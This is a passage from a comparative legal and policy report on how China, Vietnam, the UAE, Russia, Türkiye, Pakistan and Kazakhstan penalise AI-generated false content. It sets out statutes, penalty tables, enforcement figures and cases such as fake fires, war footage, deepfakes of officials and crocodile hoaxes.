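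| Public security law, Article 50 | Insult or defamation | Up to 5 days or a fine of up to 1,000 yuan; in more serious cases, 5–10 days, plus an optional fine of up to 1,000 yuan |
| Criminal Law, Article 246 | Serious insult or defamation | Up to 3 years in prison |
| Criminal Law, Article 291-1(2) | False information on the four listed subjects | Up to 3 years; 3–7 years for serious consequences |
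| Criminal Law, Article 293 | Picking quarrels, criminal form | Up to 5 years; 5–10 years for repeatedly gathering others to do it |

The basic sentence is up to five years under Article 293 and up to three under Article 291-1(2). A person who invents a corruption scandal could therefore face a longer sentence than one who invents an earthquake, although a false earthquake report is more likely to get somebody hurt. A defence lawyer could argue that the legislature settled the matter in 2015 by writing a specific offence with a short list of false claims, and that prosecutors shouldn't use an older, vaguer charge for claims not on the list. That seems right to me as a reading of the statute, but the 2013 interpretation is still in force.

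### One video, from the app to the police station

A woman who wants followers could use a phone app to generate a ten-second video of a fire that never happened at a chemical plant near her home.

The company that runs the app knows who she is because she had to verify her identity. It must review her prompt, and a careful company would refuse to show a named plant on fire. Otherwise, the video comes with a visible notice and a hidden label containing the app's code and a reference number. She crops out the notice, which breaches Article 10 of the labelling measures, and uploads the clip to a video platform without declaring that it is AI-generated.

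The platform checks the metadata for the hidden label. If the label has survived, viewers see a notice that the clip is AI-generated, and probably few of them panic. If she filmed the clip from another screen, the label is gone, and viewers get a warning only if the platform's software detects traces of AI. If it detects none, the clip could spread, leading people to ring the plant and some residents to leave home.

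Police ask the plant, which confirms that there was no fire. They then find the woman through her verified account and summon her for questioning. The *中华人民共和国治安管理处罚法* (全国人大常委会, 2025) limits questioning to eight hours, or 24 if the case is complex and could lead to detention, and requires police to record all of it when they hold it at their own premises.

Article 111 forbids a penalty based only on the person's own statement, which is a real safeguard in a system where police publicise confessions. But here the company rules provide the other evidence needed. The app's log shows what she typed and when, and if the hidden label survives in her original file, its reference number links the file to the log. Services that supply a file without a visible label must keep the log for at least six months, which is also how long police have to discover the violation.

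Someone who posts an AI-fabricated clip of a fire faces one of three outcomes. If police consider the case minor, the local station can fine the poster up to 1,000 yuan on its own authority. If they treat it as an ordinary case under Article 29, the county-level bureau can detain the poster for five to ten days. If they decide that the clip seriously disturbed social order, they open a criminal investigation under Article 291-1(2), which covers false reports of dangers and disasters such as fires, and the poster could go to prison.

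She has little chance of contesting a detention before it begins. Article 112 lets her state her case to the police, who must check the facts and evidence she puts forward. Under Article 117, a person facing a fine of 4,000 yuan or more has a right to a formal hearing, while an adult facing ten days' detention generally gets one only if the police think it necessary. She can ask for an administrative review or sue in court afterwards, but even then Article 126 lets her apply to postpone the detention only for events such as a school entrance exam, the birth of a child or the death of a close relative. Most people will have served their detention before a judge looks at the case. NPC Observer's *"Recording and Review" Guiding Cases on Fairer Regulatory Practices* (2025), from a site that follows the Chinese legislature, lists detention, access to hearings and vague offences among the broader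 issues that arose while lawmakers were revising the law.

### How many people the police punish

At a government press conference on 24 July 2026, the Ministry of Public Security said that police had handled more than 170 cases of people using AI tools to generate online rumours in the first half of the year and dealt with more than 190 people. The state broadcaster reported the remarks in *公安部：上半年共侦办利用AI工具生成网络谣言案件170余起* (王, 2026). The Chinese verb covers both police penalties and criminal cases, and the ministry didn't say how many of each there were.

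These numbers are small for a country of 1.4 billion people, and small next to the total for rumours of all kinds. Yang (2024), in *National public security bodies crack down on online rumors*, reported more than 27,000 cases and 31,000 people between January and mid-September 2024. That is about a hundred cases a day, against roughly one a day involving AI in early 2026. The comparison is rough, because there was a special campaign against rumours in 2024 and the ministry may count AI cases more narrowly. Still, AI cases probably account for only a small share of the people Chinese police punish over rumours, perhaps one in a hundred.

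Police publicise these cases through an annual operation called "Clean Net", which also targets hacking, data theft and cyberbullying, according to China Daily. On 24 November 2026, the ministry's cybersecurity bureau published ten typical cases of AI rumours under "Clean Net 2026". The state news agency's Chinese site, 新华网, reproduced them in *公安部网安局公布使用AI工具编造传播网络谣言案例* (2026). In three cases police took criminal measures against a suspect, which can include detention or bail before any trial. The other seven ended in administrative penalties. The bureau said the motive in eight of the ten was to attract attention and followers.

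The notice cites only Article 29 and Article 291-1(2), and neither fits every case well. One person used a celebrity's likeness without permission to sell goods in a livestream, which may well deserve a penalty but is closer to fraud or misuse of a person's image than to a rumour. The notice also omits the charge and the length of any detention in each case, so a reader can't work out what separates a fine from a prosecution. Like the cases that Vietnamese police publicise, these ten can't show how often police prosecute.

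Other batches had narrower themes. In June 2026 the ministry's cases included a man who used AI to create advertisements showing interviews with people in police uniform, according to Global Times' *Authorities release typical cases in crackdown on online rumors* (2026). In August it released 14 cases to protect businesses, many about car makers, as Xinhua's *China highlights AI-related content in crackdown on online rumors targeting businesses* (2026) reports. Some of these rumours were made with AI and others were about its use, such as one man's false claim that a company's genuine video was AI-generated.

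### The internet regulator's campaigns

Far more people lose a post or an account than face police action. The Cyberspace Administration runs campaigns lasting a few months in which platforms and local regulators search for banned content. It held the first campaign devoted to AI misuse in 2025 and launched a second in 2026. MLex's *China broadens AI cleanup campaign to target new security risks* (2026) describes the second as broader, also covering matters such as data poisoning and AI agents.

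The 2026 campaign had two phases. 香港中通社's *中國網信辦整治AI應用亂象 已查處賬號4.9萬餘個* (2026), from a Hong Kong news agency, gives figures for both.

| 2026 campaign | First phase | Second phase, to 2 September |
|---|---|---|
| Items removed | More than 6 million | More than 5.61 million |
| Accounts penalised | More than 26,000 | More than 49,000 |
| Websites, apps and other AI products | More than 14,000 | More than 2,400 |

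Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) presents the second-phase figures as totals for the whole campaign, but the first phase alone removed more items. The two phases total over 11.6 million items and about 75,000 accounts. That is nearly 400 accounts for every person in the police figure for AI rumours, though the campaign and the police figure cover only partly overlapping periods.

The 11.6 million items include more than falsehoods. According to Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026), the regulator also targeted content that violates children's rights, distortions of classic literature, and low-grade AI material that it called "digital swill". Xinhua's September report adds sexually explicit chatbots. Without a breakdown, nobody outside the regulator can tell how much of the total was fabricated news, or how much was lawful satire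 deleted by cautious platforms.

China also runs shorter actions between its big campaigns. The one for the Spring Festival in February 2026 targeted both AI misuse and the "malicious incitement of negative sentiments" (Jiang, 2026, *Monthlong campaign launched to tackle AI misuse and misinformation*). In June the regulator penalised accounts for invented military stories that, it said, damaged the military's image (Jiang, 2026, *China cracks down on AI-generated false military information*). In November it acted against AI impersonation of public figures (中新网, 2026, *网信部门从严查处利用AI技术假冒仿冒公众人物问题*).

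### Whether companies and users follow the labelling rules

Caixin Global (2025) reported that DeepSeek, Zhipu AI, Douyin and other large companies had introduced watermarks, disclaimers or detection tools when the measures took effect. Zhipu's chatbot, for instance, adds a disclaimer to text that users copy from it.

Enforcement since then shows that compliance is incomplete. On 12 February 2026 the regulator concluded investigations into several platforms over unlabelled AI content (Digital Policy Alert, *Cyberspace Administration published batch of typical cases*, 2026). According to a headline from 香港中通社, 13,421 accounts were penalised in a drive against false information without AI labels. Labelling came up again in the cases the regulator published on 15 September, and *Key Takeaways from the CAC’s Latest Enforcement Cases* (HexCode, 2026) lists it among four matters that companies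 should watch. *2026 AI Regulations in China* (China Briefing, 2026) attributes the tougher enforcement of 2026 partly to the labelling rules.

The police inspect AI companies too. The ministry said in July that it had inspected AI services more than 600 times in six months and had taken action more than 30 times, ranging from warnings to closure. About one inspection in twenty led to a sanction, which could mean that most services comply or that inspectors are lenient.

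None of these figures measures how often people label synthetic content. An auditor would need to upload a known set of AI files to the main platforms, some with metadata and some without, and count the notices that appear. The same test on genuine footage would show how often platforms wrongly label it as suspected AI. Until someone publishes such results, the number of accounts penalised mainly reflects how actively the regulator looks for violations.

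### What the rules are for

According to Geopolitechs' *China‘s new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content*, the regulator says the labelling measures aim to promote the healthy development of AI and protect people's rights and the public interest. In the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Deepfake Risks Are Escalating, What Can Be Done?* (2026), Xin Yanyan and Wang Yibo of Fudan University similarly describe deepfakes as a major source of risk to the information ecosystem and individual rights. Given the number of scams that use cloned faces and voices, there is no reason to doubt that this concern is sincere.

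Scholars abroad mostly see that motive alongside a political one. In *New deepfake regulations in China are a tool for social stability, but at what cost?* (2022), Emmie Hine and Luciano Floridi argued that the draft Deep Synthesis Provisions would make platforms more responsible for preserving social stability and might reduce online freedom. In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment found that information control was a central goal of China's early AI rules, but that some provisions had other purposes, such as protecting workers whose schedules an algorithm sets. He described how scholars, think tanks and competing parts of the bureaucracy all shape the rules before the state issues them, which helps to explain why one document can serve several aims.

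Human Rights in China (2026) highlights a July 2026 report by the Resilience Innovation Lab and Strategic China Policy Group, which found that political requirements have increasingly entered the technical standards for generative AI. If so, some control happens before a user makes anything, when a company decides what its model will produce.

The wording of the laws supports the view that their aims are mixed. A government that cared only about deception would still want labels, consent for face swapping and some way to trace fraudsters, but it would not need Article 4 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions, which requires AI services to follow the "correct political direction". Identity checks are harder to classify, because police could use the same records to find someone who cloned a voice to steal money or someone who made a cartoon of an official.

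## Laws and cases in five other states

In Vietnam and China, police impose most penalties for false posts without a trial. The United Arab Emirates (UAE), Russia, Türkiye, Pakistan and Kazakhstan rely more on criminal offences, which are tried in court and carry prison sentences. None of the main offences mentions AI, yet officials in all five countries have punished people over synthetic media or threatened to.

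### United Arab Emirates

Iran began firing missiles and drones at Gulf states after the United States and Israel attacked it on 28 February 2026. That day UAE prosecutors warned residents against sharing rumours or content from unknown sources. Over the following weeks police arrested hundreds of people for posts about the attacks, some showing AI-generated explosions and others genuine footage.

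The penalties that the Attorney-General announced match Article 52 of the country's cybercrime law, published in English as UAE Legislation's *Federal Decree-Law of 2021 on Countering Rumors and Cybercrimes* (2021). The article punishes anyone who posts or reshares "false, tendentious, misleading or erroneous rumors or reports". It also covers reports "contrary to what has been announced officially", so a true report could be an offence if the government has denied it. A further clause covers provocative material that would stir up public opinion, disturb the peace or harm the economy, public order or public health. In the English translation, these harms seem to qualify only the provocative material. If so, a prosecutor need not show that a false report risked any harm, though the Arabic text may differ.

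The article sets minimum penalties of one year in prison and a fine of AED 100,000 (about US$27,000). Both double if the post turns public opinion against the authorities or is made during an epidemic, crisis, emergency or disaster. The article states no maximum, but the UAE's general penal code ordinarily limits this grade of imprisonment to three years. Officials differed on which tier applied to the war, with the Attorney-General citing the lower minimum and Dubai Police warning of fines of at least AED 200,000, the crisis rate.

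On 14 March the Attorney-General ordered the arrest and expedited trial of ten people, according to a state news agency text published in Aletihad as *UAE Attorney-General orders arrest of 10 defendants for expedited trial* (2026). Some of their videos were AI fabrications showing strikes on landmarks and large fires, and others were real footage of air defences intercepting missiles. Prosecutors argued that such clips, "whether real or fabricated", could create confusion, supply hostile media with material and reveal the country's defensive capabilities.

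The next day he ordered 25 more arrests. Aletihad's *Attorney-General orders arrest of 25 defendants of various nationalities for expedited trial* (2026) lists the grounds as harming defence measures and glorifying military aggression against the UAE. Khaleej Times' *UAE arrests over misleading posts* (2026) sorts the content behind the arrests into three groups: authentic interception videos, fabricated or misattributed clips, and praise for a hostile state. Only the second group involves false content, and AI was one of several methods used. People also recirculated old footage, or added flags and dates to make a foreign incident look local.

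The government has a serious security argument. A video of an interception can show an attacker where a missile came down and which defences responded, and a convincing fake of a burning landmark could cause panic in a city under attack. Ukraine, which also faces missile attacks, made it a crime in 2022 to publish the location or movement of its forces without permission. But that argument supports an offence about military information, and charging someone who filmed a real interception with spreading false news misdescribes what they did. It also makes the arrest figures useless as a measure of AI fabrication, because officials haven't said how many of those arrested had posted synthetic media.

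Abu Dhabi police had arrested at least 375 people by early April, according to Committee to Protect Journalists' *Criminalizing Truth* (2026), a joint statement by press-freedom and digital-rights groups. Amnesty International UK's *Gulf states arrest over 1,000 and strip citizenship for online war posts* puts total arrests across the Gulf above a thousand. The joint statement concludes that blanket bans on filming attacks fail every part of the three-part test, the human-rights rule that a limit on speech must be set by law, serve a listed aim, and be necessary and proportionate. That seems too strong on the aim, since national security is a listed aim and the danger was real. The objection on proportionality is much harder to answer. A resident who reshares a fake explosion in good faith faces the same one-year minimum as the person who made it, and the word "erroneous" in Article 52 leaves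 them little defence.

Some may never reach that point, because Article 67 lets prosecutors settle an Article 52 case for money. Settlements start at half the minimum fine (AED 50,000 at the ordinary rate) before the case goes to court, and at double the minimum (AED 200,000) afterwards. A defendant with savings therefore has a strong reason to pay early rather than contest whether the post was false.

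UAE police also pursue AI fabrication on behalf of private victims. In November 2026 the head of Dubai's cybercrime department described how officers had traced an anonymous account that sent a woman AI-faked images and threats (Fouda, 2026, *How Dubai Police traced an anonymous account*). The breakthrough came from a food delivery to a public park. Article 44 of the cybercrime law fits such a case well. It punishes altering a photo or recording to defame or insult someone with at least a year in prison, a fine of AED 250,000 to 500,000, or both. The prosecutor doesn't have to show that anybody believed the image.

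The UAE's closest equivalent to an AI-specific rule is a warning from its National Media Authority in September 2026. According to Ata (2026), in *Using AI to create images of public figures?*, the authority said that using AI to generate images of national symbols or public figures without official approval would breach the country's media content standards. Those existing standards require respect for the system of government and national institutions. The warning applies to any unapproved image, even a flattering AI portrait of a ruler. It is based on respect for the state, whereas the wartime arrests were based on national security and public order. Noura Al Kaabi, a minister of state, has also linked AI to security, saying that misinformation could be weaponised if combined with AI (Al Shouk (2026), in *Fake news treated as security threat during Iran war, says UAE minister*).

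### Russia

Russia's best-known false-information offence is Article 207.3 of the Criminal Code, which parliament added in March 2022, shortly after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It punishes people who publicly spread "knowingly false information" about the armed forces, state authorities, the National Guard and volunteer formations. The basic maximum is five years in prison, according to *War censorship laws*, a page from the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA). The maximum rises to ten years if the motive was hatred or the offender abused an official position, and to fifteen if the falsehood had serious consequences.

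Sentences can be well below those limits. In the first conviction, in 2022, a court in the Zabaikalsky region fined a man 1 million rubles, then about US$16,000, when the basic maximum was three years in prison (The Moscow Times' *Russia Issues First Criminal Conviction for Ukraine War Fakes* (2024)).

A related offence, "discreditation", covers the same institutions and doesn't require a false statement. A first violation carries an administrative fine of 30,000 to 50,000 rubles, and according to EUAA, a repeat within a year is punishable by up to seven years in prison. A prosecutor would struggle to call an obviously satirical AI image of a general false information under Article 207.3, because nobody would take it as information, but could use the discreditation offence instead. A deepfake of the general announcing a retreat would fit Article 207.3 as it stands.

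The AI case that reached the police involved a fake tiger attack, not the war. A resident of Primorye, in Russia's Far East, made a video of the attack, and it spread quickly through local social media. bne IntelliNews' *Russian man faces fine for AI-generated tiger attack video* reports that worried residents contacted the authorities, who identified the clip as AI-made, reassured the public and filed a police report "to prevent the joker from causing more trouble". Wild tigers live in Primorye, so the clip was far more believable than the video of a man riding a python in Hanoi. The residents' reports are also better evidence of alarm than an official's statement that a post could have caused it.

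The authorities acted on public-order grounds and needed only an existing offence, probably Article 13.15 of Russia's Code of Administrative Offences. Since 2019 that article has allowed fines of 30,000 to 100,000 rubles for individuals who pass off false information of public importance as reliable news and thereby endanger lives or risk mass disorder. Whether a prank video was passed off "as reliable news" would depend on its caption. Members of the State Duma introduced a bill in 2024 that would make a faked face or voice an aggravating factor in crimes such as slander and fraud. The bill would not have covered the tiger video, since no real person appeared in the fabricated attack.

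### Türkiye

Türkiye added Article 217/A to its Penal Code in October 2022. Prosecutors must prove that the information was untrue and concerned the country's internal or external security, public order or general health. They must also prove that the accused spread it publicly, in a way likely to disturb public peace, and solely to create anxiety, fear or panic. The sentence is one to three years in prison. Courts increase it by half, to a maximum of four and a half years, if the offender hid their identity or acted for an organisation.

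As written, Turkey's Article 217/A is the narrowest of the five offences. The word "solely" should protect anyone with another motive, such as a satirist, a journalist who made a mistake or a person seeking followers. Many people who make synthetic media want clicks, as in most of the AI cases Chinese police have published, and a Turkish court that read the article strictly would probably have to acquit people with that motive.

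In June 2026 police in Gaziantep arrested a suspect, B.N.E., over AI-generated images that falsely showed connections with senior figures, including the head of the intelligence service and the leader of the MHP, a nationalist party allied with the government. OECD's *Suspect Arrested for Using AI-Generated Images to Impersonate Turkish Officials* (2026), the source for this account, lists the grounds as spreading misinformation and violating personal data rights. It is an entry in an incident database whose summaries are AI-generated from news reports, so the legal details need some caution.

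The second ground fits much better. Someone who fabricates photographs of himself with powerful people presumably wants to look important or exploit the apparent connection, which does not seem to amount to a sole intention to cause panic. If he used the pictures to get money, fraud would be the obvious charge. The two men in the pictures have a legitimate complaint because he used their faces without permission, and the data offence covers that without any need to consider public peace.

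Article 299 of Türkiye's penal code punishes insulting the president with one to four years in prison, increased by a sixth if the insult is public, for a maximum of four years and eight months. A post doesn't have to be untrue to breach it. Prosecutors can combine this offence with disinformation, as in the case of Alican Uludağ, a court reporter for the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle. Police detained him in February 2026 over posts on X. A court jailed him pending trial on suspicion of insulting President Erdoğan, and prosecutors were also investigating him for disinformation and for demeaning state institutions (Committee to Protect Journalists' *Alican Uludağ*). The case didn't involve AI, but someone who made a mocking AI video of the president could face both insult and disinformation charges, and a clear AI label would not prevent the insult charge.

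Turkish officials have so far described deepfakes of the president mainly as a security matter. In March 2026 the government's Disinformation Combat Center warned of a surge in fabricated videos and audio, including one of Erdoğan, and presented them as a threat to national security and social unity (OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfakes Used in Disinformation Campaigns Targeting Turkey* (2026)). It asked the public to be vigilant, which is probably the most useful response available to foreign-made propaganda because Turkish police can't easily arrest its makers.

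### Pakistan

Pakistan amended its Prevention of Electronic Crimes Act (PECA) in January 2025. The new Section 26A punishes anyone who intentionally spreads information that they know or have reason to believe is false, and that is likely to cause fear, panic, disorder or unrest. The maximum penalty is three years in prison, a fine of 2 million rupees (about US$7,000), or both. "Reason to believe" is much easier to prove than Russia's "knowingly", so a person who forwards an implausible deepfake without thinking could be guilty. Human Rights Watch called for the amendment's repeal within days, according to an EUAA source note.

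Within weeks, in February 2025, three police stations in Lahore opened cases over deepfake videos of Maryam Nawaz, the chief minister of Punjab province, and other content about state institutions (ProPakistani's *3 Cases Registered Under PECA for Deepfake Videos of CM Maryam Nawaz* (2025)). The complainants were local citizens and businessmen. One accused a man of posting an "immoral" AI-generated video of her on Facebook to damage her reputation, and gave police the link as evidence. Dawn reported that the same complaint alleged a wider campaign to defame the state and its institutions through AI-created content. Police had made no arrests when the cases became public.

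They registered the cases under PECA and three sections of the much older Penal Code. Section 500 punishes defamation, Section 504 punishes insults meant to provoke a breach of the peace, and Section 505(1)(c) punishes statements likely to incite one community to commit offences against another. The defamation charge plainly suits the complaint. Section 505(1)(c), which carries up to seven years in prison, seems out of place because a degrading video of a politician does not set one community against another. If the video was sexual, PECA already covered it. Section 21, passed in 2016 before most people had heard of deepfakes, makes it a crime to superimpose a person's face on a sexually explicit image or video, with up to five years in prison.

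The amendment added little against this kind of content because the interests at stake were reputation and dignity, which older sections already protected. The public-order language of Section 26A would have been an awkward fit. Other cases follow the same pattern. The Federal Investigation Agency arrested a man from Sadiqabad, also under PECA, for allegedly sharing AI-made videos of senior government officials (Aaj English TV's *FIA arrests suspect for making fake videos of state officials*). In September 2025 a newer cybercrime agency arrested a social media activist from the opposition party PTI over fake videos of Punjab's information minister, Azma Bokhari. Dawn's *NCCIA arrests PTI activist Falak Javed in Azma Bokhari video case* (2025) doesn't specify whether AI was involved.

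Nawaz and Bokhari may well have suffered the harm these laws exist to prevent, and women in office should not have to put up with sexual fakes. The worry is that the police treat an attack on a minister as an attack on the state, and then use the same powers against people who have only criticised the state. The authorities have already moved some way towards this by using Section 26A, along with other sections, to charge a senior employee of the national identity-card agency for allegedly derogatory remarks about the army in a WhatsApp group of colleagues (Digital Rights Foundation's *Senior NADRA Official Arrested for Alleged Anti-Army Remarks in WhatsApp Group*). It is hard to see how remarks in a staff chat could cause panic.

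### Kazakhstan

Kazakhstan, which Freedom House also rates Not Free, is the only one of the five states with a general AI law. The law took effect in early 2026 and requires labels on synthetic content. While it was being prepared, legislators planned administrative fines for deepfakes and were considering criminal liability, but had not agreed on a legal definition (Tengrinews' *Kazakhstan moves to fine creators of deepfakes under new AI legislation*). The Legal Media Center (2026), a Kazakh organisation that monitors press freedom, argues that the labelling requirement has created legal uncertainty that lets officials apply sanctions selectively.

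The older offence, Article 274 of the Criminal Code, applies to people who spread information they know to be false when it risks disturbing public order or causing substantial harm to citizens, organisations, society or the state. Spreading it through the media or the internet carries up to three years in prison, and the gravest forms, such as spreading it during a state of emergency, carry up to seven. The Legal Media Center reports with particular concern that the authorities have resumed prosecuting people under this article.

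Regional governments in Kazakhstan have filed police complaints over at least two AI videos. One showed Gauez Nurmukhambetov, the governor of the North Kazakhstan region, promoting a 9 May rally for the "Immortal Regiment", a march in which people carry portraits of relatives who fought in the Second World War. An accompanying message, supposedly from his press service, dismissed talk of a ban as "provocations by destructive forces". His administration called both fake and filed a police report for false information (Orda.kz's *AI-Generated Video of North Kazakhstan Akim Promoting “Immortal Regiment” Denounced as Fake*). The Qostanay region's administration filed a complaint over a similar video and promised to identify its creators (Loginov's *Qostanay Akimat Files Police Complaint Over AI-Generated Fake Video*).

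These are among the stronger cases in the five states. The first clip used the governor's voice and his office's name to give false information about a public gathering, and people could have turned up because of it. The harm is to public order more than to his reputation, since nothing in the clip made him look bad. His administration also did the most urgent thing by telling residents that the announcement was false. It relied on the older offence of false information, which describes impersonating a governor better than a missing AI label does.

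Reports of prosecutions over images of President Tokayev are harder to substantiate. He has threatened consequences in general terms, calling AI an "information weapon" in the hands of people who sow discord and saying that citizens must know the legal consequences of spreading "destructive" content (El.kz's *Tokayev warns AI could turn into an information weapon*). "Destructive" is not a legal category in Article 274, and it could describe a scam or an opposition leaflet.

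An AI fabrication targeted Gulnara Bazhkenova, a government critic who edited Orda.kz, the news site that reported both governors' complaints. Police raided the site in late 2025 and charged her over false information. She also received funeral wreaths and notices of her own death, and someone circulated an AI-made video in which her lawyer appeared to announce her suicide (Committee to Protect Journalists' *Joint letter to President Tokayev* (2026)). That video has two identifiable victims and is much crueller than an invented rally. If police cared mainly about what deepfakes do to people, they would give it at least as much attention as the governors' complaints. Orda's editorial team has since announced that the site would close on 1 September 2026, so one fewer outlet will be reporting on what the police do.

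Kazakh law also has an administrative penalty for slander, and courts apply it to ordinary falsehoods. One man posted a video of a mansion and claimed that the chief imam of Astana owned it and had built it with public donations. He admitted in court that he did not know who owned it and had posted the clip for views. The penalty is a fine of 707,760 tenge (about US$1,400) or twenty days' detention (Tengrinews' *Kazakhstani was fined 700 thousand for video on social networks*). An AI-generated picture of the imam at the mansion's gates would presumably count as the same offence.

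Neighbouring Kyrgyzstan has a clearer example of a penalty over an image of a president. A court in Bishkek fined a blogger 5,500 soms (about US$63) for an AI image in which he appeared to hug President Sadyr Japarov (Darakchi, *A blogger was fined for a photo of artificial intelligence hugging Japarov*). The image seems neither defamatory nor likely to disturb public order. The amount also doesn't match the 20,000-som fines that Kyrgyzstan introduced for individuals in 2025, one for fake information and one for online insults (EDnews, *Kyrgyzstan imposes fines for spreading fake information on social networks*, 2025). The court therefore seems to have used some other offence, which suggests that AI penalties don't always fall under the laws that governments advertise for them.

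### The seven states compared

The table lists the main false-information offences and, for Türkiye, the accompanying insult offence. Maximum penalties are a poor guide to what a typical defendant receives, but they affect what happens before a verdict, because a person facing several years in prison has more reason to confess, pay or delete the content than one facing a fine.

Courts decide guilt in these five states, but much of the punishment can come before trial. The first ten defendants in the UAE went straight into custody, and Uludağ was in prison before any court had judged his posts.

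| State | Legal basis | Protected interest | Maximum penalty for an individual | Who imposes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | Decree 330/2026, Articles 9 and 11 | Security, order, reputation of the state, others' rights | Fine of VND 20 million | Police |
| Vietnam | Penal Code, Article 117 | The State | 20 years in prison | Court |
| China | Public security law, Article 29 | Public order | 10 days' detention and a fine of 1,000 yuan | Police |
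| China | Criminal Law, Article 291-1(2) | Social order | 7 years in prison | Court |
| UAE | Decree-Law 34/2021, Article 52 | Public peace and order, the economy, public health | None stated; ordinarily 3 years in prison | Court, unless the case ends in a paid settlement |
| Russia | Criminal Code, Article 207.3 | The armed forces and state bodies | 15 years in prison | Court |
| Türkiye | Penal Code, Article 217/A | Public peace | 4 years 6 months in prison | Court |
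| Türkiye | Penal Code, Article 299 | The president's honour | 4 years 8 months in prison | Court |
| Pakistan | PECA, Section 26A | Public order | 3 years in prison and a fine of 2 million rupees | Court |
| Kazakhstan | Criminal Code, Article 274 | Public order, interests of citizens and the state | 7 years in prison | Court |

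## Fiction, jokes, errors and missing labels as fabricated content

Under rules on false information and AI content, police could accuse people of posting fabricated content even if they have not lied to anyone. Someone who makes a video of a factory fire that never happened and passes it off as real has lied. But the rules can also reach a person who repeats a wrong statistic that she believes, a novelist who illustrates a murder story with AI and never claims that it happened, and a photographer who posts a real picture that he sharpened with AI but did not label.

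Deliberate lies are the easiest cases to judge. In May 2023 a Chinese media company used AI to make a fake video of a huge fire at an industrial zone in Shaoxing, and two people surnamed Zhang and Chen each got 13 months in prison, according to Sixth Tone's *Death, Bans, and Fines* (2025). A report of a fire at a named place is a factual claim that residents might act on, and the company had made several such videos for money. Fiction, jokes, errors and missing labels are harder to judge, and how the law treats them depends largely on what it requires the poster to have known.

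### What the poster has to know

| Rule | Mental state in the wording | Can it reach an honest error? |
|---|---|---|
| Vietnam, Decrees 174 and 330 (fines for false posts) | None stated | Yes |
| Vietnam, AI Law, Article 7(2)(b) | Intentional and systematic deception | No |
| China, public security law, Article 29 | Deliberate, since January 2026 | No |
| China, Criminal Law, Article 291-1(2) | Inventing the information, or spreading it knowing it is false | No |
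| UAE, Article 52 | None stated | Yes |
| Russia, Article 207.3 | Knowledge that it is false | No |
| Türkiye, Article 217/A | Sole aim of causing anxiety, fear or panic | No |
| Pakistan, Section 26A | Knowledge, or reason to believe it is false | Only a careless one |
| Kazakhstan, Article 274 | Knowledge that it is false | No |
| Labelling duties in Vietnam and China | None stated | Yes, forgetting is a breach |

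Vietnam's fines depend on the content and its effects. In Lao Động's *Strengthen the processing of AI videos simulating storms and natural disasters*, a lawyer explains how the 2020 fines applied to AI storm videos and does not mention what the poster believed.

There is a decent argument for penalising false posts whether or not the poster believed them. Anyone can claim to have believed a post, and a careless post can do as much damage as a malicious one. During floods in November 2025, police in Da Lat summoned the administrators of two Facebook pages, one with 627,000 followers, for posting that the city's fuel would run out within a day or two. They admitted relying on incomplete information and unchecked rumours, VietNamNet reported. A post like that could itself cause a fuel shortage. But these administrators would probably also be liable under Pakistan's "reason to believe" test,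 while someone who had reasonably trusted a good source would not.

A law that punishes only knowing falsehoods protects people who make mistakes, but it doesn't protect fiction, because novelists know their stories are untrue. To protect fiction, liability must depend on whether the author presented the story as something that happened. Of the rules in the table, only Vietnam's Article 7(2)(b), which requires deception, comes close to this.

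### Invented murders in Chuong My and Da Lat

On 23 December 2025 Hanoi police announced a fine for V.T.D., who ran a YouTube channel of crime stories illustrated with AI. The video at issue, "Shock in Chuong My", set an invented crime in a real area on the edge of the city. Tien Dung of VietNamNet describes the channel's videos as fictional but says this one misled many viewers into thinking the crime was real.

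The police had a reasonable case. The title reads like a headline, and the channel's videos imitate crime scenes and police investigations. A regular listener would know what kind of channel it was, but someone who found the video through a recommendation might not. The case for the fine is much weaker if the video carried a clear notice that the story was invented, but Tien Dung mentions no notice.

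The Lam Dong case is harder to defend. In a VietNamNet report dated 2 April 2026, Quang Hung describes the 415 videos as "fictional storytelling videos". The woman who made them, N.T.K., lived in Hai Phong, far from Da Lat. Her channel had more than 113,000 subscribers and 10 million views, and its videos had titles about students buried alive and human remains turning up in everyday places. Quang Hung writes that the content was designed to provoke fear and curiosity, as horror fiction is.

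Some of the 415 videos may have looked like news while others were plainly tales, but the single fine of VND 7.5 million for the whole channel doesn't distinguish between them. The fine comes to about 70 US cents a video. If YouTube paid even 30 cents per thousand views, the woman earned about ten times that fine. The OECD's *Vietnamese YouTubers Fined for Using AI to Create Harmful Fake Videos*, an AI-generated summary, reports that officials also fined a group of three others. Quang Hung mentions only the woman, so the second group is best treated as unconfirmed.

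Both channel owners were arguably at fault for leaving viewers unsure whether they were watching fiction. Vietnam's AI Law, which came too late for these videos, requires commercial users to tell the public when AI content could confuse people. A penalty for failing to tell viewers would have fitted the conduct better than a finding that a ghost story was false.

### Jokes that leave the room

A joke may deceive people who don't know it is one. In May 2026 a young man in Vinh Long province added a crocodile to a photo of the Tieu Can River to tease people. Somebody reported two crocodiles, and officials searched the surrounding area for about three kilometres. In *Police determine crocodile information appearing on the river in Tieu Can*, An Nhiên reports the man's admission but mentions no penalty.

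A month later a teenager in An Giang province made a crocodile picture with Gemini, Google's AI model, and sent it to her family's group chat. Her mother told commune officials that the crocodile was real. The officials warned schools, neighbouring communes and fish farmers, and had the local radio station broadcast the news. The next morning the daughter went to the police and confessed, according to Nguyên Anh's *Crocodile image reported by people in An Giang* (2026). The commune's People's Committee fined the mother, as Trần (2026) reports in *Xử phạt người tung tin giả*. The fine was again VND 7.5 million, according to Dân trí's *Con gái dùng AI tạo ảnh cá sấu* (2026).

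Whether that fine was fair depends on whether she knew the picture was fake, which the offence didn't require anyone to establish. If she believed it was real, she was right to raise the alarm about a crocodile near a place where children swim, and fining her discourages others from doing the same. If she knew that her daughter had made it, she knowingly wasted officials' time. According to officials, she vouched for the time and place of the photograph, which counts against her but doesn't settle what she knew.

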